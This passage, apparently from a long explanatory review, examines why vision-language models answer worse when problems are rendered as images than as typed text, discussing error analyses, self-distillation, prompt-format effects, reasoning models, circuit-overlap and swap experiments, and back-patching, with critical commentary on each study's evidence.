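The percentages don't support so strong a conclusion, because they are shares of the total number of errors, which is larger for images. If a model makes 10 errors from text and 20 from images, and half of each are conceptual, the share is the same but the number of conceptual errors has doubled.

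The image errors and text errors also come from different mixes of questions. Qwen3-VL-8B gets about 85 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong when they are given as text and about 914 wrong when they are given as images, so arithmetic problems can account for many more of the image errors. When Sun and colleagues compared errors within the same model and benchmark, the difference in calculation errors was no longer significant, but differences in format errors, incomplete answers and miscellaneous errors remained.

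Short responses are hard to classify because a bare "12", for example, doesn't show whether the model miscalculated or misunderstood average speed. Even across the full range of responses, GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with the human labels (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Disagreements were most common between conceptual and reasoning errors.

### Training a model on its own reasoning

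An intervention gives better evidence. Sun and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output:

1. The model answers about 7,000 typed training problems, and the researchers save its responses, including the working.
2. They keep only the responses with a correct final answer.
3. They replace each typed problem with an image of it and keep the response as the target.
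4. They fine-tune the model to produce that response from the image. They train small added matrices (a method called LoRA) and leave the original weights fixed.

After two passes through this data, which took about two hours on one GPU, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on drawn GSM8K problems rose from 30.71% to 92.72%. Its average response to an image grew from 3.7 words to 109.9. The researchers also varied which part of the model they trained:

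| Part trained | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.56% | 30.71% |
| Language model only | 94.09% | 92.72% |
| Vision encoder only | 93.25% | 85.29% |
| Both | 93.03% | 92.57% |
| Both, with wrong answers kept in the data | 93.71% | 91.28% |

Training only the language model leaves the vision encoder unchanged, so the encoder's output must already have contained enough information to solve more than 92% of the problems. The fault therefore cannot be that the encoder loses the text.

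Training only the encoder recovers 55 of the 62 points. The language model could therefore already work through a problem in an image if the visual tokens reached it in a somewhat different form. Both results are consistent with a model that can read the problem and do the arithmetic, but whose visual tokens don't prompt it to write out its working. They don't show which part is at fault, because changing either part can correct a mismatch between the two. The encoder may have learned to make its output more like typed text, or merely to add a signal that works like the instruction "show your working".

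Keeping the wrong answers in the training data lowered the score by only 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues infer that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its correctness. But the model gets about 94% of typed test problems right, so if the training problems are similar, few of the added responses were wrong.

None of these runs trained the model on answers alone, which would have tested whether it needs the reasoning at all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *When Prompts Become Pixels*, using questions about pictures such as charts and geometry diagrams. They drew each question on a white panel above its picture and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on both typed and drawn questions. Accuracy on drawn questions rose from 53.5% to 63.2% after training on answers alone, and to 66.3% after training on full reasoning. The gain without reasoning was thus about three quarters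 of the gain with it. Their training also rewarded the model for representing a drawn question like its typed counterpart, which may account for much of the answer-only gain.

Results on MMLU give another reason to doubt that longer responses close the gap, at least on these questions. After self-distillation on MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B's responses to MMLU images grew from 7.7 words to 258, but accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 71.7%. The gap shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5 mainly because accuracy on typed questions fell from 78.4% to 72.2%. After InternVL3-8B was trained on GSM8K, its accuracy on MMLU images doubled from 33.9% to 68.0%, while its responses shortened from 122 words to 78. Sun and colleagues call their evidence "correlational and intervention-based" and say that it does not cleanly separate the possible mechanisms.

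### The image or the prompt format

Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 94.92% on GSM8K when the problem and the instruction are both in the image, but 4.47% when the problem is in the image and the instruction is typed. Both conditions include an image, so an image alone cannot be what suppresses the model's reasoning.

The typed instruction is to follow the instruction in the image and put only the final answer between tags. An image with a short typed request is the usual format of visual question answering, where the expected answer is often a word or two. Qwen2.5-VL-32B may have learned to answer briefly in that format and at length in others. This is a guess, because the detailed length tables cover only Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B. A failure to extract the model's answers could also produce a score near zero.

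Some models also do badly when the question is text. Pixtral-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each solve fewer than 20% of the typed problems, and both do slightly better with images. The request to enclose "only the final answer" in tags may lead them to write nothing else.

Sun and colleagues tested a simple remedy on six models, adding the line "Please think step-by-step." to the drawn problem:

| Model | Text | Image | Image with added line |
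|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 87.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 70.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% |

When the image prompt includes one extra sentence asking for working, Qwen3-VL-8B recovers 56 of the 63 points it had lost, with no training. This is good evidence that the model can reason from the image but does not by default. For Pixtral-12B, the same sentence fixes a problem that was also present with the typed prompt. The researchers did not add the sentence to the typed problems, so it is unknown how large the gap would be if both versions included it. The runs also differed somewhat in their decoding and rendering settings.

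The prompt-format explanation also has exceptions. Moving the instruction out of the image and typing it beside the image helped some models, though it would have harmed every model if typed instructions beside an image always led to short answers. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's GSM8K score by about 9 points, and InternVL3-8B's MMLU score from 33.9% to 69.1%, well above its score on typed questions. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, it lowered GPT-5.2's score from 100% to 71.3% and raised Pixtral-12B's from 47.6% to 79.3%. The cause of short or badly formed answers seems to vary from model to model, presumably with the formats in each model's training data.

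Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which both versions contain a picture and only the question moves from typed text into the image. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 69.3% with typed questions and 53.5% when the question was drawn above the picture and the typed prompt said only "Help me solve the problem". Two other typed prompts raised the score to 55.4% and 56.2%, recovering at most 2.7 of the 15.8 points. Adding a blank panel while keeping the question typed lowered scores by at most 1.1 points on the two benchmarks where they tried it. Neither the presence of an image nor the choice among these prompts explains most of the gap.

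Whether the question appears in text or in an image may also affect whether the model treats it as an instruction. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B one question in text and a conflicting one in the image, it followed the text question 80.5% of the time and the image question 8.1% of the time.

### Models trained to reason at length

Some models now write long reasoning before almost every answer. If leaving out reasoning causes the gap, theirs should be small. It is in *TokenSwap*, where reasoning models lose less than half as much as other models on average. The "Thinking" (reasoning) versions of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B lose 10.9 and 12.4 points.

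Liu and colleagues found mixed results with questions rendered as images. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost only 3.1 points overall. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost 1.3 points on questions about what a picture shows, but 13.3 on questions that require reasoning, where longer reasoning ought to help most.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite of what the explanation predicts, and in the same Qwen3-VL family that did well in *TokenSwap*:

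| Model | Typed question | Drawn question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 69.3% | 53.5% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 74.8% | 48.3% | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 72.6% | 58.0% | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.7% | 51.6% | 25.1 |

The Thinking models do better than the ordinary ones when questions are given as text, but worse when they are given as images. Without the lengths of their responses, we can't tell whether they generally reasoned less about the images or reasoned at length and made mistakes. The latter happened in at least one example, where Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking works through a bank reconciliation in several steps, but copies 23,000 as 2,300 at the start and ends with a balance of 17,188 instead of 38,086.

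In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) studied what reasoning contributes to lookups rather than arithmetic. Each typed question asks for a short fact from a passage shown as an image. Shi counted only questions where the model had correctly copied the answer in a separate transcription. On these, the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.7% from the image, 66.4% from its own transcript and 70.8% from the original text.

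GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking showed no significant gap between transcript and image. Shi then replaced each model's reasoning with an empty thought, so that it answered immediately. Accuracy from the image fell to 51.5% for GLM and 46.2% for Qwen. Accuracy from the transcript fell less, to 62.8% and 59.3%, leaving gaps of about 11 and 13 points. The models wrote no reasoning in either version, so shorter reasoning on images cannot have caused these gaps.

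Reasoning removes most of the gap, and Shi edited the models' reasoning to find out which part of it helps. Deleting every mention of the model's answer left no significant benefit. Keeping only the answer, 2% or 3% of the words, preserved 68% of the benefit for GLM and 81% for Qwen. This is less surprising given that a model is likely to repeat an answer that appears in its reasoning. The models don't repeat just any answer, though. When Shi inserted a wrong name or number from the same passage, GLM gave it as the answer 23% of the time and Qwen 37%.

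A transcript makes a better test because the model writes it before seeing the question, so it contains no reasoning about the question. When GLM and Qwen answered from their own transcripts with an empty thought, they still got 71% and 65% of the benefit of thinking, respectively. On these lookups, thinking helps mainly because the model recites the passage, which turns the image into ordinary text. The ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B gained 7.6 points from transcribing first but only 3.0 from reasoning freely, and the smaller gain was not significant.

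Arithmetic reverses that order. In Sun and colleagues' one-pass test, where the model transcribes the image first, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.9% on GSM8K. It scored 87.0% when the image instead contained the line about thinking step by step. After transcription, a lookup is almost finished, but a word problem still needs several calculations. Step-by-step solutions also tend to restate the problem's numbers, so the 87.0% probably reflects the benefits of both transcription and reasoning.

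Even a model that is already reasoning makes less use of an image than of text. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) inserted a false statement into a model's reasoning and measured how often the model recovered and reached the right answer. The evidence against the statement was either a photograph or a written description of the scene that also mentioned other objects. Nine of ten models recovered significantly more often with the description, by 35.5 points on average. Qwen3.5-9B recovered 40% of the time from images and 95% from text. In both versions the reasoning had already begun and contained the same false statement, so a failure to start reasoning cannot explain the difference.

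## Separate circuits for the same task

Some of the image-text gap remains when a model can read the image and writes no reasoning in either version, so part of the cause must lie inside its layers. Nikankin and colleagues found that the circuits for the image and text versions of a task share few components. The parts that process the request and produce the answer are still largely interchangeable between the two circuits, but the parts that process the image or the typed content are not. These swaps are better evidence of how the circuits differ than the low overlap is, because two typed versions of the same sum also share few components.

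### Five tasks and three models

The five tasks are counting objects, two-digit arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. For the last task, ChatGPT wrote scene descriptions and an image generator drew them. Every prompt requires a single word or number as the answer, so shorter reasoning is unlikely to have caused the gaps below. Each cell shows accuracy from text, then from images.

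| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour by position | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3% → 70.9% | 99.2% → 67.6% | 86.8% → 74.2% | 73.5% → 68.1% | 97.4% → 92.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3% → 66.1% | 25.7% → 22.7% | 77.4% → 80.6% | 83.4% → 45.0% | 98.3% → 69.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.3% → 73.4% | 99.0% → 87.5% | 76.1% → 46.0% | 80.7% → 66.5% | 98.7% → 92.6% |

Text does better in 13 of the 15 cases. Some of the differences may arise because the text and image sets don't always contain the same items. To compare circuits position by position, the researchers needed every typed prompt in a task to have the same layout, so they dropped names that didn't fit. This left Qwen2-VL with 416 typed prompts for factual recall, compared with 1,265 photographs.

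### Finding a circuit

A component here is one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position in the prompt, so the same head at two positions counts as two components. The search starts with a prompt, such as "56 + 14", and a randomly chosen second prompt with a different answer, such as "56 + 34". The researchers consider only the first digit of the answer, so the logit difference (LD) is the model's score for "7" minus its score for "9".

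Attribution patching with integrated gradients then estimates how much LD depends on each component *u*:

$$E(u) = \left| (a'_u - a_u)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a_u}\bigg|_{\,e' + \frac{i}{k}(e - e')} \right|, \qquad k = 5.$$

Here *a* and *a′* are the component's activations on the first and second prompts, and *e* and *e′* are the corresponding vectors that enter the backbone. The method averages the gradient at five inputs, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way from *e′* to *e*, and multiplies the result by the change in activation. Nikankin and colleagues average this score over three quarters of the prompts and keep the highest-scoring components.

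They use the remaining prompts to test whether those components are enough. The model runs on "56 + 14", but every component outside the circuit *c* takes its activation from "56 + 34". Faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that survives, averaged over prompts:

$$F(c) = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{c} - \mathrm{LD}_{\varnothing}}{\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\varnothing}},$$

where LD<sub>∅</sub> is the logit difference when every component takes its activation from the second prompt. Suppose LD is 6 in the intact model and −4 with everything replaced, since the model then prefers 9. If it is 4.5 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.5 + 4)/(6 + 4), or 85%. For each model, task and version, the researchers use the smallest circuit they tested that exceeds 80%.

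These circuits vary widely in size. In Qwen2-VL, the circuit for typed arithmetic contains 1% of the model's components and the one for drawn arithmetic contains 3%. In Pixtral and Gemma 3, seven of the ten image circuits contain 20%. Some of those seven are probably larger than necessary. The reported sizes jump from 10% to 20%, and the two 20% circuits for factual recall from photographs reach 95% and 93% faithfulness, so a size in between might well have been faithful enough.

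### Measuring the overlap

Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit by position into data, query and generation parts. They measure the overlap between two parts as intersection over union, the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either. Large circuits share components by chance, so the researchers also compute the overlap of random sets of the same sizes and rescale:

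$$\text{normalised overlap} = \frac{\text{overlap} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

For example, suppose there are 300 components at the query positions and each circuit uses 100 of them. Two random sets of 100 would share about 33, for an overlap of 33/167, or 0.20. If the real circuits share 46, their overlap is 46/154, or 0.30, and their normalised overlap is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

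Across the models and tasks, normalised overlap is close to zero at the data positions, 12% on average at the query positions and 38% at the generation position. The query figure is the most surprising because the request is nearly the same text in both versions. At the data positions, no visual token corresponds to the typed 5, so the researchers ignore position and compare only which heads and neurons appear. Even by this looser standard, the circuits share barely more components than expected by chance.

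The measure tends to understate sharing when the circuits differ in size. If an image circuit of 200 components contains all 50 components of a text circuit, the overlap is only 50/200, or 0.25. The normalisation corrects for chance but leaves the maximum at 1, which circuits of different sizes cannot reach. Image circuits are larger than text circuits in 14 of the 15 cases, but most of the extra components may be at the data positions, where an image has many more tokens, so it is unclear how much the size difference affects the 12%.

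### Swapping parts of the circuits

Two circuits with no shared components can still perform the same computation. Suppose two heads both copy the tens digit to the last position, and either one alone is enough for the task. If the search picks one head for the text version and the other for the image version, the two circuits will have zero overlap.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compared the circuits that language models use to parse arithmetic with those they use to parse language. The circuits were sometimes similar in structure, but a circuit found for one task did poorly on the other.

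Nikankin and colleagues therefore tested function directly. To swap the query parts, they run the text version with its own data and generation parts but with the query components selected for the image version, and do the same in the other direction. Writing *D*, *Q* and *G* for the three parts, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[F\big(D_{\text{text}} \cup Q_{\text{image}} \cup G_{\text{text}}\big) + F\big(D_{\text{image}} \cup Q_{\text{text}} \cup G_{\text{image}}\big)\Big],$$

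with the first term measured on text prompts and the second on image prompts. They rescale it so that 0 is the result with random components in place of the swapped part and 1 is the faithfulness of the original circuit.

Swapping the query or generation parts has little effect, but swapping the data parts lowers faithfulness to the level of random components. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models process the request and produce the answer in functionally equivalent ways in the image and text versions, but process the data completely differently.

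Swapping the query and generation parts changes only which components stay intact. It moves no activations between runs, so the intact components still compute from the current prompt. The swap's success therefore shows only that the components chosen for images are also enough for text. The image and text versions of the task may still encode the same information differently. The success could also come mainly from the few components that the circuits share, if those are the most important ones. Running the swap with only the shared components would show whether this is the case.

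The failure at the data positions is harder to dismiss. Because the score averages both directions, a result at the random level means that neither direction worked well. This failure is also to be expected, because the model receives a typed digit as a known symbol but has to assemble a drawn one from patches.

This difference doesn't necessarily cause the image-text gap, although Nikankin and colleagues call it the leading cause. Pixtral counts better from images than from text and is slightly better at naming colours from them, yet its data parts overlap as little on those tasks as on the others. So a model can process images and text with different components without doing worse on images. The paper's stronger evidence about causes comes from another intervention, back-patching, which raises accuracy on images.

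### Low overlap without any images

A low overlap between circuits can mean little, because text-only models also show it when the same task is written in two formats. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in words, such as "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". For each format, they defined the circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. The overlap between the circuits for digits and for words averaged 0.145 in English, 0.078 in Spanish and 0.069 in Italian.

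Two random sets of 1% would overlap by about 0.005, so the English figure is about 0.14 after normalising for chance. That is close to the 12% overlap between images and text at the query positions. The figures are not strictly comparable, because de Varda and colleagues leave out attention heads and don't separate positions. Still, typed digits and typed words overlap about as little as images and text do, so the 12% is weak evidence that images receive special treatment.

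Greater overlap with the circuit for digits went with higher accuracy. The models solved a median of 87.4% of the sums in digits but only 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian, and the overlaps followed the same order. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their circuit for digits were also more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). In 12 of the 13 models, the model engaged its circuit for digits more on the English problems it solved than on those it failed.

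The same comparison would be useful for images. If models fail on drawn sums because they don't use the text circuit, they should use it more on the drawn sums they get right than on those they get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compare whole tasks and don't report circuit use for individual problems.

The search method also affects overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two attribution methods to the same tasks in five language models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 when each component was a head or a whole MLP block, and 0.16 when each was a neuron. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with the first method, had an overlap of 0.56.

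Nikankin and colleagues used one method throughout, so a change of method did not lower their figures. Neuron-level instability is a more direct concern, because neurons count for half of their overlap score. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each example and looked for neurons that appeared in at least half of the circuits. With the first method, these neurons made up a median of only 3.9% of an example's circuit. Averaging over many prompts, as Nikankin and colleagues do, should reduce the noise, but how much remains is unknown. They could have measured the remaining noise by finding the text circuit twice, once from each half of the typed prompts. If those two circuits overlapped by only 30%, for example, the 12% overlap between text and images would be much weaker evidence that the circuits are separate.

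But Li and Subramani also found that neuron circuits are not just noise, since silencing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than silencing another task's neurons did.

The measured overlap also depends on the cut-off for circuit size. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared circuits for arithmetic written as symbols, as code and as word problems. The overlap was highest with about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the circuits grew. Nikankin and colleagues fix the faithfulness at 80% and let circuit size vary from 1% to 20%, so differences in size may explain some of the variation in overlap between tasks.

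*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard methods return one circuit per task even if the model handles different examples in different ways. The factual recall task includes questions about athletes, landmarks and musicians. If the typed and photographed sets contain these in different proportions, their average circuits could differ for that reason alone.

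The choice of criterion matters just as much in recent VLMs. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that pick out the relevant image among several. They tested whether a head attends to that image and, separately, whether a small trained network can identify the image from the head's output. In two sizes each of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, the two resulting lists of 100 heads had only 35 to 47 in common. Silencing the heads on both lists had the most consistent effect on the models' answers.

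By contrast, the attention criterion produced very similar lists of heads across models. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B started from the same language model but have different vision encoders and training data, and they shared 86 of their top 100 heads. This suggests that the original text training largely determined which heads would later select images. That would be surprising if images had simply acquired separate mechanisms.

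### Image processing in more recent studies

The models in the swap experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. Later circuit studies include newer models, but none of the studies discussed here repeats the swap. Several examine only the image version of the task, which helps show what the separate data parts might be doing.

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts, using pairs of images that differ only in the number of black dots. They replaced activations from one image with those from the other and checked whether the model's answer changed to the other image's number. Before layer 15, replacing the activations of the visual tokens changed the answer. After that, the visual tokens' influence fell sharply and the last prompt token became the main influence, peaking at layer 23. Of the 784 attention heads, 43 had a substantial effect.

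Replacing the question's tokens had almost no effect. The question was the same for both images, so the experiment could detect only information about the count. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the importance of query positions in the swap test. Nikankin and colleagues ask for the count of one kind of object among several, and their second prompt can ask about a different kind, so their query circuit may handle which objects to count.

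In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLP blocks of Gemma 3 4B with networks trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret. When the model received an image of "1 + 2", features for the look of the numeral 3 became active in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that the model does part of the sum with visual features.

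If so, the drawn sum involves a computation with no counterpart in the typed one, which would help explain why the data parts can't be exchanged. The evidence is limited, though. It comes from one model, people grouped the features by hand, and the researchers say they can't easily distinguish features that carry out a calculation from those that represent its result.

Specialised heads also appear in the Qwen3-VL family. *Gaze Heads* (2026) reports that about 100 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B attend to the part of the image that the model is describing, and that their attention shifts when the description moves to another part. Models from 2 to 32 billion parameters have comparable sets of heads.

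### Shared representations of tasks and numbers

Some parts do seem interchangeable, and this is supported by experiments that move activations, unlike the swap test. Luo, Darrell and Bar (*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, 2024) studied how a model represents the task it has to perform. They gave it five typed examples of a task, such as "persimmon: orange" for naming the colour of a food, and saved the vector at the last position before an answer. They then showed the model a picture with no instructions and inserted the saved vector at the same layer and position. If the model names the colour of the pictured food, the vector has carried the task from text to an image.

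Over six tasks, the inserted vector gave Idefics2 an accuracy of 51%, compared with 1% for the picture alone. Examples made of pictures gave at most 43%. Ordinary prompting with the typed examples gave only 18%, mostly because the model described the picture and ignored the examples, so it is a weak comparison. On questions from a standard visual benchmark, the inserted vector had a smaller advantage, with 69% against 63%.

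The vector can even come from a different model. Idefics2 is based on Mistral, a text-only language model. A vector from Mistral worked as well in Idefics2 as one from Idefics2 itself, giving an accuracy of 52%. Adding images therefore seems to have left the task representations largely unchanged.

The relation to apply, such as "name the colour", transfers between text and images, but the model still has to recognise the strawberry in the picture. In the layer where the task vectors grouped by task, the vectors of the examples themselves grouped by whether they were pictures or text. This matches the swap results, in which the processing of the request could be exchanged but that of the content could not. The agreement is more convincing because the two experiments used different models and methods.

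Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (*Beyond the Readout*, 2026) asked a similar question about numbers in the native model Gemma 4 12B. They took the residual stream at the last prompt position in layer 43 of 48 and learned 22 directions that control the answer. If the model has computed 52 and they replace its coordinates along these directions with the coordinates from a run that computed 71, it usually writes 71. They learned separate directions for typed and drawn sums, then used the directions from one version to intervene on the other.

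When the operation stayed the same, directions borrowed from the other version had 53.2% of the effect of the version's own directions, on a scale where random directions score zero. Fitting a rotation between the two sets raised this to 71.8%, and adding a single change of scale raised it to 91.4%. The researchers tested this on sums they had not used for fitting, and random rotations failed. So the model arranges numbers in nearly the same pattern for both versions but in different directions, and in the mapping from text to images, the steps between numbers are about a third smaller for images.

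The shared pattern could just be preparation to print the same digit. To test this, Juan and colleagues isolated 13 of the 22 directions that the output layer does not use to choose the digit. When two answers had the same first digit, swapping the number along those directions left the first digit unchanged but changed the second to match the swapped-in number in 77.6% of cases. The model therefore represents the whole number before it starts writing. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, showed the same pattern of results.

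The answer parts can be interchangeable even if the two versions encode numbers differently, because the swap leaves each component working on its own run's activations. These experiments reveal little about why images lead to more errors, since Juan and colleagues used only sums that the model got right in both versions, and the calculation is mostly over by layer 43.

### How training on images changes the processing of text

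The image and text versions of a task pass through the same backbone, so learning to process images can also change how a model processes text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) studied this in binding, which is how a model tracks what belongs with what. In their task, a small transformer receives a list such as "red circle, green triangle", is then told that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B, and must identify which item is red. It can use position, based on red coming first in the list, or content, linking "red" to "circle" wherever the pair appears. Buzeta and colleagues call the second method symbolic.

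After training only on typed lists of up to eight objects, the transformer was perfect on such lists but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer ones. Buzeta and colleagues then trained it on pictures of the objects, and later on a mix of pictures and text, still with no more than eight objects. Its accuracy on longer typed lists rose to 69.5%.

To test whether each model relied on position or content, the researchers built pairs of inputs for which the two methods would give different answers, and patched activations from one input to the other. In the last layer, the text-trained model relied almost entirely on position and the image-trained model mainly on content. They think the models differ because an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't indicate the answer.

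Pictures also use many more tokens than words, so the model might have benefited just from practice with longer inputs. Inserting meaningless tokens into the typed lists during training raised accuracy to 57.5%. That is 12 points below the image-trained model, but the standard errors are 6.8 and 3.3 points, so the advantage of pictures over filler is less certain than the change of method.

Released models show a shift in the same direction. The influence of content on binding is 1.8 times that of position in Qwen3 and 2.5 times in Qwen3-VL. The ratio rises less between Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL, from 1.38 to 1.50. On a text-only task that requires two lookups in a long passage, Qwen3-VL averages 63.5% and Qwen3 48.2%, while Qwen2-VL and Qwen2 are almost equal. The VLMs differ from their base models in all their later training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training on images. But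 it means that a VLM's text circuit may differ from its base model's, even when the representation of the task has barely changed, as in Idefics2.

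## Image content that comes to resemble text only in later layers

The circuits for images and text differ most at the data positions, where the model processes the picture or the typed content. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that visual tokens there come to resemble the matching text tokens too late. The similarity grows through the layers, but by the time it is high, the question tokens have already received most of the image information they use. Copying visual tokens from later layers into earlier ones raises accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average. This suggests that images benefit from more processing before the rest of the model uses them. It is much less certain that they benefit because the processing makes them resemble text.

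### Measuring similarity layer by layer

The hypothesis builds on *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu and colleagues, 2024), which argued that language models share representations across languages and modalities. In such models, the visual tokens from an image of a cat gradually approach the vector for the word "cat".

Nikankin and colleagues applied this idea to whole matched pairs. At each layer ℓ, they take the vector *v* of each visual token, find its highest cosine similarity with any data token *t* of the typed version in the same layer, and average over the *n* visual tokens:

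$$S^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{j}\,\cos\!\big(v_i^{\ell},\, t_j^{\ell}\big).$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a drawn "5 + 4" has only three visual tokens, with these invented similarities to the typed tokens:

| Visual token | "5" | "+" | "4" | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
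| Over the plus sign | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| White background | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The score is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4. The background counts as much as the digit, and the closest text token doesn't have to be the right one. If the visual token over the 5 were closest to "4", also at 0.6, the score would still be 0.4. A rising score could mean that visual tokens come to represent the right content, or only that they move closer to text vectors in general. Scoring each image against the text of an unrelated prompt would help to distinguish the two.

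The similarity score rises with depth in all three models, at different rates. In Gemma 3 12B, it is high through most of the layers, yet the model does 16 points worse at counting from images than from text, and 30 points worse at naming colours. Late similarity therefore can't be the whole cause of the gap between image and text performance.

### When other positions read the image

The hypothesis also requires the question and answer positions to get information from the image tokens before those tokens closely resemble text. Several experiments suggest that much of this transfer happens in the middle layers. In the counting study by Che and colleagues, replacing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's visual tokens after about layer 15 had little effect on the answer.

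*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a broader test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models. Starting from either end of the model, the researchers replaced the computations for visual tokens with average values in progressively more layers. Accuracy often fell only a little when the replaced layers were all early or all late, but it fell much more once they included the middle layers. Doing the same to text tokens reduced accuracy in almost every part of the model.

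By the end of a run, the text positions hold a lot of information about the image. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a model an image of random noise but, at every layer, inserted the text tokens' vectors from a run with the real image. The model could still recover the answer. In ordinary runs, though, the model handles some tasks mainly by drawing directly on the visual tokens, with the text tokens as a secondary source. For those tasks, content that appears late in the visual tokens may still appear early enough for the model to use.

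Measurements also differ on which layers attend most to the image. *HiViS* (2025) reports that attention to visual tokens drops sharply in the first layers and stays low. In PaliGemma-3B, Shanbhag and colleagues found that the last token's attention to the image peaks in the second-to-last of 18 layers. How early image content must resemble text for the model to use it probably depends on the model and the task.

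### Back-patching step by step

To make the later visual tokens available sooner, Nikankin and colleagues used back-patching:

1. The model processes the image and question as usual, and the researchers save the visual tokens' vectors at a source layer, such as layer 20.
2. The model processes the same prompt again. At an earlier destination layer, such as layer 15, the researchers overwrite the visual tokens' vectors with the saved ones.
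3. The run continues. The question tokens can now read the layer-20 vectors at layer 15, and the visual tokens pass through the layers in between a second time.
4. The researchers repeat this for many pairs of layers, copying one, three or five neighbouring layers at once, and keep the most accurate setting for each model and task.

The average gain of 4.6 points closes about 32% of the image-text gap, but the gains vary widely. The table shows how many points back-patching added to image accuracy, out of the original gap. "No gap" means the model already did better with images than with text.

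| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 4.2 of 8.4 | 1.3 (no gap) | 2.9 of 15.9 |
| Colour by position | 0.6 of 12.6 | 4.0 (no gap) | 1.5 of 30.1 |
| Factual recall | 0.3 of 5.4 | 2.4 of 38.4 | 1.8 of 14.2 |
| Sentiment | 2.1 of 4.8 | 17.8 of 28.6 | 5.5 of 6.1 |

Arithmetic gained about 8 points on average. Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on sentiment raises the overall average considerably, and without it the average would be about 3.7 points. Back-patching nearly closes Gemma 3's gap on sentiment but barely narrows its gap on colours. On factual recall, Qwen2-VL's gain of 0.3 points amounts to about four of 1,265 photographs. The researchers suggest that recognising a pictured person or place may need better processing at the query positions too.

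These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The appendix lists the best layers for each model and task but doesn't mention a separate set of questions for choosing them. The paper's 75/25 split of the prompts was used only to find and test circuits. In a model with 28 layers, the search as described covers up to 585 settings, and the best of that many will look good partly by luck. Qwen2-VL's gain on sentiment comes from only about five of 245 images.

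In a larger test on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, back-patching raised accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL, 4.0 for Pixtral and 4.6 for Gemma 3. The researchers don't describe using separate questions to choose the layers here either, but gains of this size in so large a sample are unlikely to be entirely due to luck.

The best layers to copy between don't always fit the timing hypothesis. The paper describes copying from the upper half of the model to the lower half. But the best reported setting for arithmetic in Qwen2-VL copies from layer 11 to layer 7, both in the lower half, and the best setting for colours copies from layer 18 to layer 15, both in the upper half. If the useful content appeared only late, copying from a layer as early as 11 shouldn't work best.

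### Resemblance to text or extra computation

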